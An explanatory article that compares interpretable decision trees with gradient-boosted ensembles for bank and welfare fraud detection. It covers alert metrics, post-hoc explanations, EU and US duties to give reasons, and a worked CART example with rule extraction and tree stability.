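# Choosing between decision trees and gradient-boosted ensembles for fraud decisions

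## Fraud alerts, decision trees and boosted ensembles

Fraud detection means picking out, from a large stream of payments, accounts or claims, the few in which somebody is trying to get money by deceit. Banks, online merchants, insurers and welfare agencies all do it, usually with a mix of software and staff. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, compiled from data reported by the industry, puts payment fraud in the European Economic Area at 4.2 billion euros for 2024, 17 percent more than in 2023.

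For a long time, fraud detection software consisted of rules that experts wrote by hand, and in many banks it still does. A rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "new payee and amount over 1,000 euros". The alternative is to fit a model to past cases, and much of the debate is about two kinds of model. A shallow decision tree is a short flowchart that a person can read from top to bottom. A gradient-boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees. It usually catches more fraud, but nobody can read it that way. Choosing between them means deciding how much extra fraud, if any, to let through in order to have a model that people can check.

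### Four steps, and who needs a reason at each

Catching fraud takes more than a model. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, divide the work of a retail bank into four steps: alerting, investigation, action and monitoring. (Three of the four authors work for a consultancy with a rule-learning method of its own, which matters more for their views on models than for this description.)

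Software screens payments for fraud because there are too many for people to check each one. It either releases a payment or raises an alert, marking the payment as possible fraud, and the bank then suspends it. At this point the customer wants a reason, especially an honest customer whose transfer the bank has suspended by mistake.

In the investigation step, an analyst reviews the alert and either releases the payment or confirms the suspicion. Analysts' time is scarce. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues cite an industry study in which manual review makes up a quarter of fraud costs, and *FAA Framework* (2025), which presents a system for automating card-fraud investigations, lists alert fatigue among investigators' main problems, along with the duty to document every piece of evidence. An analyst who gets a reason as well as a score can start by testing the reason instead of reconstructing the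 case from raw data. There is a little evidence that this helps, though it comes only from the impressions of three full-time analysts. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), they spent a month with a system for finding money mules (people who pass stolen money through their own accounts) that attached a written list of red flags and supporting reasons to its alerts. They reported that the text let them judge whether an alert was plausible before committing to a full investigation.

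Action means closing an account, trying to recover the money, reporting the customer or going to court. At this stage, the reasons have to persuade outsiders. TRACFIN, the French anti-laundering authority, expects a report explaining why a deposit or transfer is suspicious, and courts need concrete facts, partly to distinguish criminal from civil liability.

Monitoring comes afterwards, when staff study which frauds were missed and how fraudsters have changed their methods, then adjust the alerting. Fraudsters test the system for gaps and imitate good customers, so a model fitted to last year's fraud becomes less accurate, which is known as concept drift. Monitoring also produces much of what auditors need. Auditors are people other than the model's builder who check what it does, why, and to whom. A planner in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a study of how staff deal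 with automated alert handling, said: "All the reasoning behind actions taken with alerts is important." That includes alerts closed by software without human involvement. The study found that a risk score alone would not satisfy auditors or regulators in those cases, and case investigators may have to reopen them later.

In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) distinguish local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which cover the model's behaviour as a whole. Customers mostly care about local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones. A model can provide good explanations of one kind and poor explanations of the other.

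### How the two models work

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. For a payment, the first question might be whether the payee is new. If so, the next might be whether the amount exceeds 1,000 euros; if not, whether the bank has seen the customer's phone before. After a few questions, each payment ends up in one of a handful of groups, called leaves. A leaf's score is the share of past payments in it that were fraudulent, and the bank flags the leaves with high scores. A program builds the tree from past data, choosing at each step the question that best separates fraud from the rest. Every route from the top to a flagged leaf is a rule, so a reviewer who knows nothing about the program can print the tree on one page, question its thresholds and work out which payments it would stop. The scores are coarse, because two payments in the same leaf get the same score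 however much they differ in other ways.

A boosted ensemble is also made of decision trees. The program grows one small tree, which gets many payments wrong, then another to correct those errors, then another to correct what remains, often for hundreds of rounds. Each tree adds a positive or negative number to the payment's score. Hundreds of small corrections can pick up weak patterns that a single short tree misses, and Nesvijevskaia and colleagues note that XGBoost, a widely used program for building such ensembles, often does better than other models on fraud data. Any one of its trees may be as easy to read as a shallow decision tree. But the score depends on all of them, and a large amount may raise it in one tree and lower it in another, so a reviewer who reads a single tree learns almost nothing about why the bank stopped the payment.

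### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A shallow tree is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its logic without a second tool. A boosted ensemble usually needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the common methods. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so an analyst might see that the new payee added more to the score than the amount did. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, for instance that the payment would have gone through if it had been under 800 euros.

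The distinction matters because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would equal the model, and the bank wouldn't need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

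An explanation that matches a model's outputs can still mislead, because it may reach them from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, an explanation could point a fraud analyst to a customer's postcode when the ensemble had used a different feature correlated with it.

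Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the original, and her argument is strongest against explanations of that type. It applies less clearly to SHAP, which splits up the model's own score.

### Counting right and wrong alerts at an invented bank

Comparing the two models requires a few measures, which are easiest to explain with a numerical example. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 99,000 are legitimate and 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 1 percent of the legitimate payments and 180 of the fraudulent ones. A confusion matrix is a table that counts these payments in four cells, according to whether each was fraudulent and whether the model flagged it.

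| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 (true positives) | 820 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 990 (false positives) | 98,010 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,170 | 98,830 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all fraud that the bank flags, here 180 out of 1,000, or 0.18. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags, here 990 out of 99,000, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud, here 180 out of 1,170, or about 15 percent. So even with a false positive rate of only 1 percent, about 85 percent of alerts concern honest customers. The 1,170 alerts come to about 39 a day, and the French bank whose cheque deposits Nesvijevskaia and colleagues studied had staff to review no more than 30.

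A better model at the same false positive rate would still produce 990 false alerts but catch more fraud. Each 0.01 increase in recall means ten more frauds caught a month. If recall doubled to 0.36, precision would rise to about 27 percent (360 of 1,350 alerts).

Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, is useless for this purpose. The bank's model gets 98,190 payments right, or 98.2 percent, but a model that never raised an alert would get 99 percent.

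All these figures are for a single threshold. The model scores each payment, and the bank flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the operating point is the point on the curve for the threshold the bank has chosen. In the example, the operating point has a false positive rate of 0.01 and a recall of 0.18. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers, explains that the threshold should be higher when false alarms are costly and lower when misses are.

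AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Most model comparisons report AUC, but it also counts thresholds that no bank would use, and Google recommends it only when the two classes are roughly the same size.

Real fraud is much rarer than the invented bank's 1 percent. The EBA and ECB report 2024 fraud rates, by number of payments, of 0.015 percent for cards, 0.068 percent for cards used remotely and 0.002 percent for credit transfers. At the remote-card rate, 100,000 payments would contain 68 frauds. The same model, with the same recall and false positive rate, would catch about 12 of them among roughly 1,010 alerts, a precision of just over 1 percent. The assumed 1 percent fraud rate keeps the arithmetic simple, and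 it is closer to what a bank might see among payments that earlier checks have already filtered.

The counts in the confusion matrix are also somewhat uncertain. A fraud that nobody noticed is recorded as a legitimate payment, and other frauds come to light only months later. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues therefore put much less trust in the counts of true negatives and false positives than in those of true positives and false negatives. A few of the 990 "false" alerts may have flagged real fraud.

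### What makes a fraud decision high-stakes

Rudin reserves the term high-stakes for predictions that deeply affect people's lives. Whether a fraud alert qualifies depends mostly on what the institution does with it. Having to confirm a card payment by text message before it goes through is a nuisance. A suspended transfer can make a house purchase fall through, and an account closure can leave a person unable to receive wages. A welfare agency that stops a benefit while it investigates a claim may be cutting off a household's only income, and a report to the authorities puts the customer under suspicion of a crime. The same model score can lead to any of these outcomes, and the more serious the outcome, the greater the need to give a reason for the decision.

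Missed fraud hurts people too. For credit transfers, the EBA and ECB found that customers bore around 85 percent of the losses in 2024, and the average fraudulent transfer was 2,155 euros. Customers would therefore bear much of the loss from the 820 frauds that the invented bank lets through, so the bank can't assume that the more readable model is the cautious choice.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative may be too many. No fraud model comes near that standard. The invented bank makes 1,810 errors a month, and any realistic replacement for its current system would make many hundreds. It is more workable to require that people can find the errors, trace them to a cause and correct it, which is why it matters that they can read the model.

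Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Rudin calls the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and reports never having found a high-stakes decision that required a black box, including in financial risk assessment. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results led to better data and then to better predictions. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues think interpretable models may well not be accurate enough for fraud. They also find the choice difficult because alerting benefits from the most accurate model, while investigation, action and monitoring all need one that people can understand.

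Suppose a bank has built both models and the ensemble has the higher AUC. Whether being able to check the tree's rules justifies a somewhat lower AUC depends partly on how many more of the 1,000 monthly frauds the ensemble catches at the false positive rate the bank actually uses. It also depends on whether anyone checks the rules, since a bank that never audits its tree misses those additional frauds without benefiting from rules it can check.

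## Establish who must be given reasons for a fraud decision

Before comparing models, an institution should list the people to whom it owes reasons, because that list sets the minimum a model has to meet. Most of the law on explaining automated decisions developed around credit scoring, so the institution also needs to establish which fraud decisions that law covers.

### Customers in the European Union

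The EU rules that deal most directly with stopped payments are easy to meet. Under the 2015 Payment Services Directive, a bank that refuses a payment must tell the customer and, if possible, give its reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. A bank that blocks a card must also give its reasons, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. These duties apply whether a clerk, a rule or a model made the decision. An explanation such as "the payment came from a device we had not seen before" would probably meet them.

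Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law authorises them. Recital 71, in the preamble, names fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

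The invented bank's software suspends all 1,170 flagged payments before an analyst sees any of them, so software alone makes each of those decisions. A ten-minute hold probably doesn't affect the customer significantly, but one that makes a house purchase fall through probably does. The bank can't always tell in advance how serious the effect will be, so it is safer to prepare explanations for the worse case.

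A fraud decision can fall under Article 22 even if an analyst reviews the alert. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

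The closest parallel in fraud is a company that sells risk scores to banks or merchants. If its clients turn away nearly everyone above a certain score, the company probably owes those people an explanation itself. The judges were concerned that otherwise nobody could give one, since the lender generally doesn't have the information. The position is less clear when a single bank both scores payments and decides on them. Most of the invented bank's alerts are false, so careful analysts will release most of the payments, and the score doesn't determine the outcome. If they confirmed nearly every alert, their review would be a formality, and a court could well treat the score as the decision.

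The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her implied very good credit. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year.

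According to the EU judges, someone subject to an Article 22 decision can use Article 15 to request a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, and the model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is what a counterfactual explanation provides.

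Both kinds of fraud model can pass this test. With a shallow tree, staff can read off the customer's route and put it into plain words. With a boosted ensemble, sending the customer hundreds of trees would fail the test, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, for instance from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. That explanation must describe the assessment "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet ran into trouble partly because its account of the score did not seem to match the assessment the operator had used, and the court held that it must explain the real one. Rudin objects that a separate explanation can be wrong about the model, and such an error is therefore a legal risk as well as a scientific one. Counterfactuals carry less of this risk because the bank can run the altered payment through the ensemble and see whether the outcome changes.

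### Payments and benefit claims under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists uses that qualify. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A model that stops payments made with stolen cards is therefore not high-risk on this ground. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to systems whose main intended use is fraud detection. A bank would have difficulty claiming the exception for a model that it used mainly to predict loan defaults and incidentally to spot forged payslips. The exception doesn't cover systems for detecting money laundering, but these are outside the high-risk category in point 5(b) anyway unless the bank also uses them to assess creditworthiness.

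Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and it has no exception for fraud. The Commission gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud before a case handler takes over. It considers this system high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension. Human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list. Rotterdam's former model for choosing which benefit recipients to investigate is an example of this kind of system.

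The EU AI Act allows ensembles in high-risk systems. Article 13 requires that the institution using a system can interpret its output, and Article 14 requires the same for the people overseeing it, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The drafters evidently expected some models to need such tools. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements.

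The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it can hardly operate before the classification does. The Commission's guidelines are also a non-binding draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. A welfare agency choosing a model now should still plan for these duties, since it may well be using the same model in 2030.

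### Credit applicants in the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22, and the nearest rule covers only credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that takes "adverse action" against someone must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the person that they can ask for them. The lender generally has 30 days to send this notice. The reasons aren't specific enough if the lender writes only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the decision followed internal policy.

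Whether a fraud flag leads to adverse action depends on what the lender does with it. Refusing a credit card application because a model suspects a false identity is adverse action, and so is closing one customer's credit account on suspicion of fraud. Declining a single purchase at the till generally isn't, because Regulation B excludes it unless the refusal amounts to closing the account or worsening its terms. Ordinary transfers and debit payments from a deposit account involve no credit, so if the invented bank were American and handled only those payments, it would owe no Regulation B notices for its 1,170 alerts. It might still have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a firm that acts against a consumer because of a consumer report to tell the consumer and name the agency that supplied the report. This matters to banks that buy fraud scores from such agencies.

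The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to its algorithm's complexity. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else.

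These circulars offer less support than they once did, because the CFPB withdrew many of its guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), counts 67, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. A lender that wants to rely on either circular should check it against the list in the withdrawal notice. Even if a circular was withdrawn, the duty to give specific reasons remains, because it is in Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

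The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 29 October 2026 over the removal or narrowing of three of the regulation's protections. The CFPB's proposal covered disparate impact (neutral policies that hit some groups harder), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose lending programmes. The CFPB did not propose removing the duty to give reasons.

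### Validators and bank supervisors

For fifteen years, the main American guidance on checking banks' models was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which also replaced a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance.

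The agencies write that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. Validators should examine whether the model's design is sound. Where theory offers little guidance, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models, so a bank could use a shallow tree as a benchmark for its ensemble. They also treat complexity as a source of risk, which implies closer scrutiny of an ensemble than of a tree doing the same job. Banks that buy a model may not receive its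 code or methodology, but the agencies still consider it sound practice to understand the model's design, data and performance.

The agencies' definition of a model excludes deterministic, rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Rules that a fraud expert wrote by hand therefore probably fall outside the guidance. A tree fitted to past fraud is probably covered because a statistical procedure chose its thresholds, even if staff copy its paths into the same software as the handwritten rules. A fitted tree therefore still needs validation, though it is easier to validate than a boosted ensemble.

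### Tipping off suspects

Banks must keep some reasons from the customer. A bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the authorities, and fraud often leads to such reports because the thief has to move the stolen money. Article 39 of the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive forbids the bank, with limited exceptions, from telling the customer that it has filed a report, will file one, or is analysing the matter for that purpose. An EU regulation with a similar ban replaces this rule on 10 July 2027. American law also forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction as suspicious.

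The ban on tipping off doesn't cover every fraud alert. If a thief has used a customer's card, the bank can usually tell the customer why it stopped the payment. If the bank suspects the customer of passing on stolen money, it must not disclose any report it makes of that suspicion. The bank often doesn't know which case it is dealing with when the alert is raised, so an automatic message should contain only what would be safe to disclose in both, such as that the payment was unusually large for the account. The full reasons go into the case file for analysts, investigators and, if necessary, a court. Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU and national law to restrict customers' rights of access to prevent and detect crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

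### Whether rules have to stay secret

Another worry is that fraudsters will use the bank's reasons to avoid detection. If the invented bank announced that it flags payments of over 1,000 euros to new payees, a thief could split the average fraudulent transfer of 2,155 euros into three payments and stay under the limit. The counterfactual explanation that the EU judges suggested has the same problem. Telling a customer that a payment of under 800 euros would have gone through reveals a threshold, and the customer may be the fraudster. But the judges offered it only as one possibility, and in many cases a bank could explain which factors counted, and how, without stating the exact cut-off.

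Rudin is sceptical of this case for secrecy, arguing that a model people can game was probably badly designed. If a score measures the right thing, people who work to improve their score will improve the thing itself. This is fairly persuasive for credit, where paying off debts may both raise a score and make the borrower safer to lend to. It applies less well to fraud, since a thief can split a transfer to look less suspicious without making it any less fraudulent. Still, secrecy protects a threshold only for a while, because fraudsters can find it by sending test payments, whichever kind of model the bank uses.

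Secrecy also doesn't automatically justify refusing a request for reasons. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims such a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, and EU trade-secrets law lets courts restrict who sees documents and attends hearings. The ruling wasn't about fraud controls, but the same procedure would suit them. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, partly because the state had kept the risk model secret and the court could not check it.

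Whether an auditor can read a model does not depend on whether the model is public. A bank can show a one-page tree to its auditors in confidence without publishing it, and publishing an ensemble would not make it easier to read. The need for secrecy counts slightly against the tree because a thief who obtained it could find its gaps by eye, though a thief who obtained the ensemble could search it for gaps by computer.

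### The minimum that a model must meet

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. They require adequate reasons, and what is adequate depends on who receives them.

| Recipient | What the institution owes | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU customer whose payment the bank refuses | Notice, and reasons if possible | One plain reason for each refusal |
| EU customer subject to a significant automated decision | An explanation on request, and human review | A faithful account of a single score |
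| US applicant refused credit for suspected fraud | The specific principal reasons | The factors that counted most in that refusal |
| EU benefit claimant, once the high-risk duties apply | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Output that case handlers can interpret |
| Authority receiving a report, or a court | The facts behind the suspicion | A link from the score to evidence in the file |
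| Validators and supervisors | Evidence of the design, tests and limits | A way to check the model as a whole |

A shallow tree meets most of these needs with little extra work, though someone still has to translate its conditions into plain language and collect the evidence. An ensemble can meet them if the bank has tested the ensemble's explanations against the model and staff know how to use them. If a vendor will not provide reasons for its ensemble's individual scores, a bank should not use that ensemble for any decision it has a duty to explain, however much fraud the model catches.

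## Grow a shallow decision tree and turn it into rules

The most widely used way to build a decision tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. It grows the tree from the top down, choosing one question at a time. Working through the steps once by hand makes it easier to see what the finished rules mean and why two competent analysts can get different trees from nearly the same data.

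### Choosing the first question

Suppose the invented bank takes a sample of 10,000 past payments, 100 of them fraudulent. For yes-or-no outcomes, CART normally uses Gini impurity to measure how mixed a group is. If p is the share of fraudulent payments in a group, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p(1 − p). A group with no fraud has an impurity of 0, and a group that is half fraud has the maximum, 0.5. For the whole sample, the impurity is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

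A tree can split on a yes/no feature such as "new payee" in only one way, but it can split on a number such as the payment amount in many. The usual procedure, described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), is to sort the values in the data and try a threshold midway between each neighbouring pair. If the sample has payments of 990 and 1,010 euros and none in between, 1,000 euros is one of the candidates.

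For each candidate, CART works out the impurity of the two groups it would create, averages them in proportion to their size, and subtracts the result from the impurity of the original group. The candidate with the largest reduction wins. These are two of the candidates in the bank's sample:

| Question | Payments answering yes | Payments answering no | Reduction in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the payee new? | 2,000, with 80 frauds | 8,000, with 20 frauds | 0.00045 |
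| Is the amount over 1,000 euros? | 2,300, with 69 frauds | 7,700, with 31 frauds | 0.00024 |

For the first question, the fraud rates are 4 percent and 0.25 percent, so the impurities are 0.0768 and about 0.0050. Their weighted average is 0.2 × 0.0768 + 0.8 × 0.0050, or about 0.01935, which is 0.00045 below 0.0198. The amount question gives about half that reduction, so "new payee" goes at the top of the tree. Both reductions are small because fraud is rare, but the choice of split depends only on which is larger.

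Choosing the question that leaves the fewest errors doesn't work here, because most payments in all four groups are legitimate. The best single label for each group is still "legitimate", so the tree makes 100 errors before and after either split. Gini impurity still falls, because one group now has sixteen times the fraud rate of the other.

### Later splits, stopping and class weights

CART now treats the 2,000 payments to new payees as a sample of their own. Asking whether the amount is over 1,000 euros divides them into 400 payments with 60 frauds and 1,600 with 20. Among the 8,000 payments to known payees, the same question separates 1,900 payments with 9 frauds from 6,100 with 11, and the impurity hardly changes. If no other question does better there, the bank can stop on that side. The tree then has three leaves:

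| Leaf | Payments | Frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee, over 1,000 euros | 400 | 60 | 15 percent |
| New payee, 1,000 euros or less | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25 percent |
| Known payee | 8,000 | 20 | 0.25 percent |

Without limits, CART keeps splitting until every leaf is pure or no further split is possible, and so memorises the sample. Users therefore set a maximum depth, a minimum number of payments per leaf, or both. They can also let the tree grow and then prune the branches that don't help on held-out data. The minimum leaf size matters a lot for fraud. A leaf with three frauds in ten payments has a fraud rate of 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 7 to 65 percent. For the leaf with 60 frauds in 400 payments, the range is roughly 12 to 19 percent.

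Many users also apply class weights, which make each fraud count as several payments. They often give the two classes equal total weight, so each fraud in this sample would count 99 times. The root impurity then becomes 0.5, and the reductions become about 0.18 for the new-payee question and 0.11 for the amount question. The new-payee question still gives the larger reduction here, but in other data the weights can change which question does.

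Weights also distort the fraud probabilities shown in the leaves. With a weight of 99, the top leaf shows a fraud probability of 95 percent instead of 15. Even the leaf with a true rate of 1.25 percent is labeled fraud because its weighted probability exceeds 50 percent, so a bank that followed the labels would stop all 2,000 payments to new payees, 1,920 of them legitimate. It is safer to use weights only to grow the tree, then calculate each leaf's fraud rate from the raw counts and choose the threshold separately.

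### From a path to a rule

Each leaf becomes a rule when you join the answers on the path from the top of the tree with "and". The first leaf becomes "if the payee is new and the amount is over 1,000 euros, raise an alert". Some rules can be shortened. In a deeper tree, if a path required an amount over 1,000 euros and later an amount over 2,500, the rule would need only the second condition.

Each payment follows exactly one path through the tree, so the tree's rules never overlap. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) contrasts trees with other rule models on this point. Handwritten fraud rules often overlap, and when four of them trigger, an analyst may have to work out which one matters. A bank can also load only the rules it wants into its existing software, and methods such as RIFF pick out those with few false positives.

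With this rule, the case file for an alert on a transfer of 1,800 euros could state:

- The payee is new and the amount is over 1,000 euros.
- Of 400 similar payments in the sample, 60 were fraudulent.
- Payments to new payees of 1,000 euros or less had a fraud rate of 1.25 percent, and payments to known payees 0.25 percent.

The analyst can see straight away that 340 of those 400 payments were honest, and that the useful next step is to find out who the payee is and whether the customer really chose to pay them. The rule doesn't show that this transfer is fraudulent or that new payees cause fraud.

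The customer needs less detail, such as "We have paused this payment because you haven't paid this person before and the amount is fairly large. Please confirm that you want to make it." This message is accurate and doesn't reveal the 1,000-euro threshold. Some evidence suggests that customers don't want the whole tree. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how lay people respond to different forms of explanation, participants thought trees were logical, but one found them hard to explain to family, and another wanted to see only their own position on the branch. The participants were judging matters such as house prices, so a bank would still have to test its own wording.

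### How rules multiply with depth

Each further level doubles the number of leaves in a full binary tree, so a tree of depth d can have up to 2^d rules, as *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) points out. The number of conditions a reviewer must read depends on whether they are checking one prediction or the whole model.

| Depth | Leaves, and so rules | Questions in the diagram | Conditions if every rule is written out | Conditions behind one alert |
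|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 160 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 384 | 6 |

Going from depth 3 to depth 6 doubles the work of checking an alert but makes the written rules sixteen times as long. An analyst may find a depth-6 tree usable even when an auditor can no longer explain what it does overall.

There is no agreed point at which a tree stops being readable. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) sets a limit of 32 rules with at most five conditions each, which corresponds to depth 5. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a limit of five to nine conditions for human understanding. In its tests, CART trees limited to depth 20 far exceeded that and were less accurate than trees limited to depth 4. Both limits on conditions come from general research on how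 people think, not from tests with auditors. For a fraud model that somebody has to approve as a whole, depth 3 or 4 seems a sensible starting point, since the full diagram fits on one page and a reviewer can question every threshold in a single meeting.

Depth is only a rough guide to how easy a tree is to interpret. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish et al., 2025) cites a user study in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret and, among trees with the same number of leaves, preferred the deeper ones. This suits fraud detection, where a good tree is often lopsided. In the example, 8,000 of the 10,000 payments leave the tree after one question, so any further questions apply only to the other 2,000. A lopsided tree of depth 6 with nine leaves may be easier to check than a full tree of depth 4.

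Decision trees can grow large. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a comparison on general tabular data, CART trees tuned in the usual way averaged about 80 leaves. Trees that a language model built step by step averaged about 21 leaves and often had better test scores. Even 21 leaves is a lot to check, so a bank that wants a one-page tree has to set that limit itself.

### Where CART trees go wrong

CART is greedy. It chooses the split that is best now, without checking which later splits it makes possible. Marton shows this with 20 invented Titanic passengers, described by age and by a high or low fare. Splitting on fare first reduces the impurity by almost nothing, so CART starts with age and reaches 85 percent accuracy at a maximum depth of three. A method that searches differently splits on fare first, then on age, and reaches 95 percent. Marton designed the data to show this difference, and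 both accuracies are measured on the training data. But fraud has similar patterns. For example, an unfamiliar phone may be weak evidence by itself but strong evidence when the payee is also new, and CART could miss that combination.

According to Marton, looking two or three questions ahead before each split often brings little improvement over pruning, takes much longer, and can produce worse trees.

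Trees are also unstable. Suppose the bank also records whether it has seen the customer's phone before, and that 2,000 payments with 79 frauds came from unfamiliar phones. Splitting on this feature reduces the impurity by 0.000435, slightly less than the 0.00045 from splitting on new payees. If only 78 of the 100 frauds in the next sample go to new payees, and the phone figures stay the same, the tree will split on the phone first. A change in two payments out of 10,000 has then changed the first split, and every rule below it may change too.

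The new tree might catch fraud just as well. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), an introduction for physicists, says that with enough data the different trees perform equally well. But the bank's auditors would have to review the new rules from scratch, and a customer whose payment was accepted in March might have a similar one stopped in April with no fraud-related explanation. To reduce the problem, a bank can keep the questions fixed between full reviews, updating only the fraud rates in the leaves, and consider stability when it selects a tree. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) considered stability in six case studies. In four of them, the most stable candidate was shallower and had fewer nodes than the one with the highest AUC, so more stable trees may often be easier to read too.

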